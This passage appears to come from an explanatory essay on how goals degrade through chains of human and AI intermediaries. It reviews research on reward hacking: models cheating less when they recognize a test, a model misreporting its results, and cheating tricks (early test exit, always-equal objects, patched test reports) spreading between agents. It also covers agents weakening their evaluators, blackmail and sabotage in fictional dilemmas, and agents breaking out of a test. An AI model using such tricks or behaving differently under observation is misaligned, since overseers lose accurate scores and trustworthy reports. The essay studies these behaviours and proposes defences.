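In October 2026, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that GPT should follow both the letter and the spirit of instructions. It should try to satisfy all the likely readings of an ambiguous request, and check with people who might not endorse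 their own request on reflection.

The Spec also limits this by warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user asks GPT to send an angry email, GPT can point out that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as the user's decision. The same applies to instructions from developers and from OpenAI. GPT also may not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden work to another agent. An intermediary that follows these rules can use its guess about the goal to fill gaps in its instructions and raise objections, but not to overrule its principal.

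These are statements of intent rather than results. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### What happens when everyone guesses

Intermediaries who interpret the goal independently may work against one another. Suppose two managers each have an 80 percent chance of guessing correctly whether the owner wants problems solved or costs cut. If their guesses are independent, they will disagree 32 percent of the time. With five managers, the chance of some disagreement is 67 percent. One manager might hire specialists while another cuts the developers those specialists depend on. Literal targets could also be wrong, but everyone would be following the same plan. The company can avoid most such conflicts by having one person settle each doubtful point and enter the answer in a record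 that everyone uses.

Departures from a target are also hard to audit. A script can count late tickets, but someone has to judge whether each was late for a good reason, and a worker whose ticket was late because of a long lunch can claim the delay served the owner's goal. Workers should therefore record each exception and the reason for it before the deadline passes. If they make exceptions for 5 percent of tickets, there will be 2,000 a year. Reviewing a random tenth of these, at half an hour each, would take 100 hours, as long as the audit of 200 tickets.

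People and AI agents can also game a statement of purpose. *Robust Delegation*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns, "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked." If the company rewards workers whenever customers agree that their problem is solved, the workers may try to persuade customers that there was never a problem. It is therefore safer to use the purpose only to interpret targets, not as another score to reward.

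The essay also suggests that an agent judge a plan by its current understanding of the owner's goal, instead of by the approval the plan will win later. This gives the agent less reason to change the owner's mind in order to win approval. Some danger remains, because an agent that tries to satisfy people's preferences may still benefit from making those preferences easier to satisfy.

Another remedy limits how hard the agent pursues its own guess. A *quantilizer* starts with a collection of ordinary actions that people trust, keeps only the fraction f that looks best by its estimate, and picks one at random. If the average error in the trusted collection is at most c, the agent will overestimate its choice by at most c/f on average. Suppose a support agent chooses from replies that experienced workers have sent, and its estimates of the replies' quality are off by at most 0.2 points on average.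 If it picks at random from the best-looking tenth, it will overestimate the result by at most 2 points on average. But an agent that works this way has no particular reason to build sub-agents that do the same, so every brief has to include the limit.

A wrong guess also affects everyone below the intermediary who made it. If the manager wrongly decides that the owner cares only about large customers, every worker will neglect the small ones. Faults in a target that is followed literally spread just as widely, but the owner can at least trace them to the original order. The manager should therefore pass down the owner's original words along with the new interpretation, so that a worker can notice a mismatch and object. Trying the change with one team first would also limit the damage.

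### When to follow the target literally

Letting workers make exceptions to a target helps only if the target fails often enough. Suppose the one-day limit defeats the owner's goal for 10 tickets in 100. Workers recognize 8 of these but also make needless exceptions for 5 percent of the other tickets. If each good exception is worth $10 and each needless one costs $4, the company gains $80 and loses $18. If the limit fails for only 1 ticket in 100, the company gains $8 and loses about $20 with equally skilled workers. With these figures, a strict limit is better if the limit fails for fewer than about 2.4 percent of tickets.

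A literal target is also better when other people plan around it. If the developers have promised to start repairs at nine each morning, a worwho delays the list of faults to improve it may waste their time. Limits that protect people should also be firm, because a single wrong exception can do serious harm. An agent that may not copy private customer data shouldn't copy it even if it thinks the owner would approve. Constantin describes a similar division in the Model Spec, where most rules are defaults that users and developers can change and the firm limits protect people.

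The intermediary may also benefit from the exception. A manager whose bonus depends on satisfaction scores can easily believe that the owner would want difficult customers left out of the survey. Someone who doesn't stand to benefit should decide whether to allow the exception.

Finally, an instruction may have a good reason that the intermediary doesn't know. The sentence missing from the Mars Polar Lander's software didn't mention false signals, so a programmer who dropped it as pointless would have caused the same failure. If an instruction seems pointless and there is time, the intermediary should ask about it before ignoring it.

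*Intelligent AI Delegation* distinguishes narrow tasks with strict specifications from open-ended ones in which the agent may set its own subgoals. A single brief can include both kinds of instruction if it marks which are which. For example, the manager could tell workers never to show one customer's data to another, but allow them to exceed the one-day limit when closing the ticket would leave the problem unsolved.

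## Whether more capable AI intermediaries restore or erode the goal

Suppose the support desk manager is an AI agent, and the company replaces it with a newer model every few months. The director still asks it for higher satisfaction scores. A better model may infer sooner that the director wants customers to stay, determine that a one-day limit won't achieve this, and send hard tickets to a developer. It may also find sooner that scores rise if the survey goes out before customers have tried the fix.

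Both discoveries require seeing what the survey misses, so an agent that can repair a target can usually exploit it too. Greater capability could therefore lower or raise the carry-over factor, depending on how the agent uses that insight and how hard it searches for a higher score.

### Early experiments on optimizing too hard

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. Its score is a proxy for people's real opinion. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2023) measured the effects of optimizing too hard for this score. A large reward model stood in for human judgment, and smaller ones trained on its ratings served as proxies.

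In one of their methods, the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let d describe how far this selection moves the answers from what the model would normally write (it is the square root of a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The true score then improves by about

d × (α − β × d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of 2 for α and 0.5 for β, picking the best of about 150 answers gives the largest improvement. The best of 22,000 gives three quarters as much, and the best of 24 million gives none.

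Larger reward models, which measured the goal better, allowed more optimization before the decline. A larger model writing the answers gained less from optimization, but its decline didn't start any sooner. In this early test, the damage came from the amount of optimization, and the size of the model writing the answers made little difference.

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explained the rise and fall in true performance by the angle between the goal and the proxy. Every possible behaviour can be represented as a point in a many-sided solid. While the angle is below 90 degrees, a step straight toward a higher proxy score also serves the goal. But an agent that reaches a wall of the solid can only slide along it, and the new direction may lead away from the goal. In their simulations of small artificial environments, true performance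 eventually dropped in about a fifth of cases. They also derived a rule for stopping in time that requires only an upper limit on the angle, but it can give up much of the possible improvement.

### How often the newest models exploit a flawed test

An AI system is *reward hacking* when it games a task to get a higher reward or test score. Testers look for this with tasks that contain a deliberate loophole. In the LessWrong forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave one such task to two successive versions of Anthropic's most capable public model. Some of the prompts began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

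| Model | Cheated, ordinary prompt | Cheated, with the added line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

These results are very tentative, as peralice acknowledges, and Fable 5.2 cheats unusually often on this task. Across a whole set of such traps, it cheated about 10 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also exploited an accidental loophole in another task, and it seemed to take advantage of weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5. In some of the traps, it described its solution falsely, giving numbers that differed from those in its code.

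The newer model may behave better, or it may be better at recognizing traps. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects Anthropic's figures on how often its models recognize a test. Investigators read the models' internal activity during audits and judged whether a model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. They found this in 32 percent of transcripts for Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour. If this awareness accounts for most of the improvement, then, just as some American air is cleaner only on the days when monitors run, the lower cheating rates won't carry over to ordinary work.

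Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from the company's earlier rating of very low. The card attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

Larger model size and more reasoning can also have opposite effects. In the train puzzles, GPT-5 took far fewer shortcuts than the smaller GPT-5 nano, but GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts as it reasoned more.

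### A habit that spreads from agent to agent

An AI intermediary can also learn to cheat from the agents it works with. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models to cheat on programming tasks, then showed those models' work to other models without this training.

An automatic test checked each program, and a program could cheat in three known ways: stop the test early and report success, return an object that counts as equal to any answer, or add a file that turns failures into passes in the test report. Hu and colleagues counted a program as a cheat only if it used one of these tricks, passed the ordinary test and failed a stricter one. They manually checked 400 of the programs they had counted, and all were real cheats.

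Each model received several programs that had passed the test on other tasks, presented as its team's earlier solutions, and then wrote a program for a new task. The table shows how often it cheated after seeing five examples. In the last column, the examples came from the sixth agent in a chain of honest models, each of which had learned from the one before.

| Model | Altered test report | Early stop | Early stop, from the sixth agent |
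|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25% | 12% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74% | 15% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16% | 9% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 28% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% |

Small models rarely copied the tricks, perhaps because they couldn't recognize or reproduce them. Several much stronger models often copied them, even though the examples in the first two columns came from models with only 12 or 14 billion parameters. But GPT-5.5 almost never cheated at this stage, and Opus 5 altered the test report much less often than Opus 4.7. Capability makes copying possible, but how often a capable model does it depends on other things, probably including training.

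However, a low rate of cheating on first attempts can be misleading. When a program failed, Hu and colleagues showed the model the error messages and let it try again, for up to eight rounds. After seeing ten examples of the altered test report, GPT-5.5 cheated in 0.4 percent of its first attempts, but in 25 percent of the tasks where its first attempt failed. A support worker might likewise ignore a colleague's trick until a ticket is about to miss its deadline.

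Cheating also spread through a shared memory, where agents could look up one another's past programs and test results. Over twelve rounds, Opus 4.7 cheated in 29 percent of its programs when its partner used the altered test report, while GPT-5.5 didn't cheat at all.

Agents can also pass cheating down through their instructions. When Hu and colleagues asked one of the cheating models to write plans for other agents, about 70 percent of its plans told the other agent to cheat. When both agents could revise their work after a failure, Llama 3.3 70B cheated on 41 percent of the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 percent and Opus 5 on 2 percent. With an honest planner, no model cheated on more than 1 percent. Some capable agents can therefore largely resist instructions to cheat, but many still follow them.

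A manager can do harm without cheating. In another experiment, an orchestrator assigned each task to one of four agents after seeing the agents' past programs and how often those programs had passed the test. Several orchestrators chose the cheating agent more often than they chose an honest version of the same model. They could have noticed the cheating in the programs, but apparently gave more weight to the pass rate.

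These experiments cover only three tricks in Python programs. The cheating models were first trained on thousands of synthetic documents about the tricks, then rewarded for passing a test they could fool. Models that went through only one of these steps passed on almost nothing.

### When cheating grows and when it dies out

In a chain where each agent learns from the passing programs of the one before, the share of cheats can grow or shrink. Hu and colleagues derive a factor that determines which happens when cheats are still rare:

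R = k × θ / u.

Here k is the number of examples each agent sees, θ is the chance that it cheats when exactly one of those examples is a cheat, and u is the chance that it passes the test when none are. Cheating spreads if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1.

Suppose 2 percent of the programs passed down are cheats and each agent sees five, so about one agent in ten sees a cheat. If a tenth of those agents copy it, 1 percent of all new programs are cheats. If another 40 percent of new programs pass honestly, cheats make up about 2.4 percent of the passing programs, and R is 1.25. If 80 percent pass honestly, the share of cheats falls to about 1.2 percent, and R is 0.625.

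A good argument for more capable agents is that an agent that can solve the task has less need to cheat and leaves behind more good examples. In the experiments, cheating generally faded in chains that used the full set of tasks but persisted in several chains limited to tasks the model usually failed. A company may lose this advantage if it gives each better model harder work.

R can also change along the chain. Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs increasingly included comments justifying the early stop, and these comments became more persuasive from agent to agent. On hard tasks, the estimated R was below 1 for cheats without such comments, but 3.4 for cheats with them (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3). The formula assumes a fixed response to each cheat, so a company that measures R only at the start could miss later growth. Even with R below 1, cheating can spread if it is already common.

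Adding honest examples can reduce cheating. Hu and colleagues estimated that cheating would stop growing in the Gemini chain if about 53 percent of the candidate programs had passed the stricter test. When they tried several proportions, cheating grew with no added programs, persisted at 36 percent, and declined at 53 and 69 percent. At 69 percent, all three chains had stopped passing on cheats by the third agent. If the support desk's agents learn from old tickets, the company should therefore give them tickets whose solutions someone has confirmed, instead of every ticket that closed on time.

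### What code review achieved

The simplest remedy in these experiments was to ask each agent to review its program before submitting it, and to rewrite it if it passed the test without solving the problem. This reduced cheating in every model, but most still cheated sometimes.

A separate reviewer that could accept or reject each program stopped most cheats. When the other agents could try again after getting the reviewer's comments, several reviewers let almost no cheats through. But the strictest reviewers also rejected some correct solutions. Most reviewers accepted more cheats when they knew the program had passed the automatic test. A reviewer at the support desk should therefore read the customer's complaint and the reply before seeing whether the ticket met its target.

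A higher R requires a stricter reviewer. When cheating is rare, it shrinks if the chance of accepting a cheat is less than 1/R times the chance of accepting any other passing program. With R at 3.4, a reviewer who accepts 90 percent of the other passing programs must accept fewer than about 26 percent of the cheats. At the upper end of R's confidence interval, the limit is 14 percent.

### From gaming a measure to weakening it

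Better reviewers help only if the agents can't make review harder. Wang and Huang model agents that neglect whatever their evaluators don't check. They conjecture that below some threshold of capability, an agent games a fixed measure (the Goodhart regime), and that above it, the agent also spends effort on producing work that its evaluators can't judge accurately (the Campbell regime).

The reason is that real work has diminishing returns. In an invented example, an agent earns 10√h points for h hours of real work and one point for each hour it spends making its work harder to check. Another hour of real work adds about 5/√h points, which is more than one until h reaches 25. An agent that can do the equivalent of 20 hours of work therefore does only real work, while one that can do the equivalent of 40 hours spends 25 on real work and 15 on making it harder to check.

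| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| Agents put too little effort into aspects of quality that nobody checks | Proved within the model |
| The share of aspects that evaluators check falls toward zero as agents gain tools, if evaluation budgets grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools | Proved within the model |
| Above some level of capability, agents begin to weaken their evaluation | Conjecture with a partial argument |
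| Just above that level, a more capable agent may leave the principal worse off | Conjecture |

The partial argument is that real work yields more at first and hiding faults yields more eventually, so the two returns must be equal at some point. But Wang and Huang don't show in general that this happens only once, so there may be no single threshold. The last conjecture also requires more than diminishing returns. In the example, real work levels off at 25 hours but doesn't fall, so the owner loses only if weaker evaluation also changes how the agent spends those hours, for instance by moving them from diagnosis to quick replies. Wang and Huang model one principal and one agent and leave chains to future work.

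The opportunity to weaken a measure may matter as much as capability, since people also weaken measures and don't need exceptional ability to do it. Wells Fargo employees entered false phone numbers so that the bank couldn't survey their customers. The small models that altered the test report did something similar, although Wang and Huang exclude changes to an evaluator's own code from their definition.

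Some evidence supports the milder assumption that stronger agents produce work that is harder to judge. When reviewers in the programming experiments knew that a program had passed its test, they generally accepted more cheats from closed models, whose developers keep them private, than from open ones. The closed models were mostly stronger, but they also differed in other ways. After OpenAI agents broke out of a test in July 2026, the evaluation group METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how they were scored.

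### Knowing the goal and acting on it

Re-anchoring requires an intermediary to know the goal. But a manager can know exactly what the owner wants and still pursue the score, and so can an AI agent. Hu and colleagues used synthetic documents that described each trick as misaligned behaviour that developers don't want, but all four of their models learned to use the tricks once training rewarded passing the test. In a separate experiment, prompts that forbade cheating delayed and reduced it but didn't prevent it.

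They also asked one of these models about the tricks. When asked in general terms, it correctly identified them as cheating, but when asked about its own program, it often described the same trick as a way to prevent cheating. Since it could already identify the tricks as cheating, explaining the goal again would probably have achieved little.

Some training seems to change what a model does with its knowledge. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by unethical means such as blackmail or sabotage. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, used such means in 22 percent of cases. The paper then compared several kinds of additional training.

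| Additional training | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of refusing in similar dilemmas (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing their own ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

Giving reasons helped much more than showing the right action alone. In the advice to users, the model itself had no dilemma to resolve, so this training looked least like the test. It still worked as well as 28 times as much training on dilemmas like those in the test, and it led to better results in a separate audit of the model's behaviour. Training on those dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in such audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky because misbehaviour becomes harder to detect without becoming much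 rarer.

Earlier training also affects what a model learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how the models should behave, then on examples. Two models trained on identical examples could still learn different values, depending on the documents used earlier.

None of this shows that a model will resist a flawed target when its training rewards high scores. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to make a model less likely to learn reward hacking in an environment that encourages it. The improvements did survive further training, but this was a mild test because that training rewarded harmless behaviour. In another project, Anthropic had Claude agents devise alignment methods, but it didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. In *Interpretability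 team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote for the company's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

A company could ask an AI manager whether a help-page link would solve the lost-invoice problem before giving it the ticket and the one-day limit. If the manager says no but then sends the link anyway, the company should change the target or choose another model.

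### Measuring a model's carry-over factor

To measure how much of an inherited error an intermediary passes down, a tester has to plant an error in the intermediary's target and look for it in the target the intermediary sets for the next level. Suppose the tester randomly gives an AI manager either a sound scoring rule or one that gives 10 undeserved points to every ticket that closes unsolved. Either way, the manager can read the owner's goal and the customers' complaints. It then writes a scoring rule for the workers, and the tester calculates how many undeserved points this new rule gives an unsolved ticket.

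If the average is 6 points after the faulty rule and 2 after the sound one, the manager adds 2 points of its own and passes on 4 of the 10. Its carry-over factor is

(6 − 2)/10 = 0.4.

If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, 400 runs with each rule give a standard error of 0.07, which is small enough to distinguish a factor of 0.8 from 1.

The tester could then repeat the experiment with older and newer models, and have each choose from either 3 or 300 rules by their predicted effect on satisfaction scores. If better understanding restores the goal, the factor should fall from older to newer models when the number of options stays the same. If harder search erodes the goal, the factor should rise with the number of options. If both happen, the company should use the newer model but limit the number of options it considers. The tester should also tell the model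 in some runs that it is being tested. If the factor is lower in those runs, the tester should rely on the others, which should look as much like ordinary work as possible.

Nobody seems to have published such a measurement for any model. The closest is the estimate of R for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it describes how a way of cheating spreads while the target stays the same at every hop. The experiment with planted arithmetic faults involved only one agent. A company can run the test on its own AI manager, and should repeat it whenever it changes the model, because results for one model may be a poor guide to the next. For example, the rate of copying the altered test report fell from 74 percent with Opus 4.7 to 16 percent with Opus 5.
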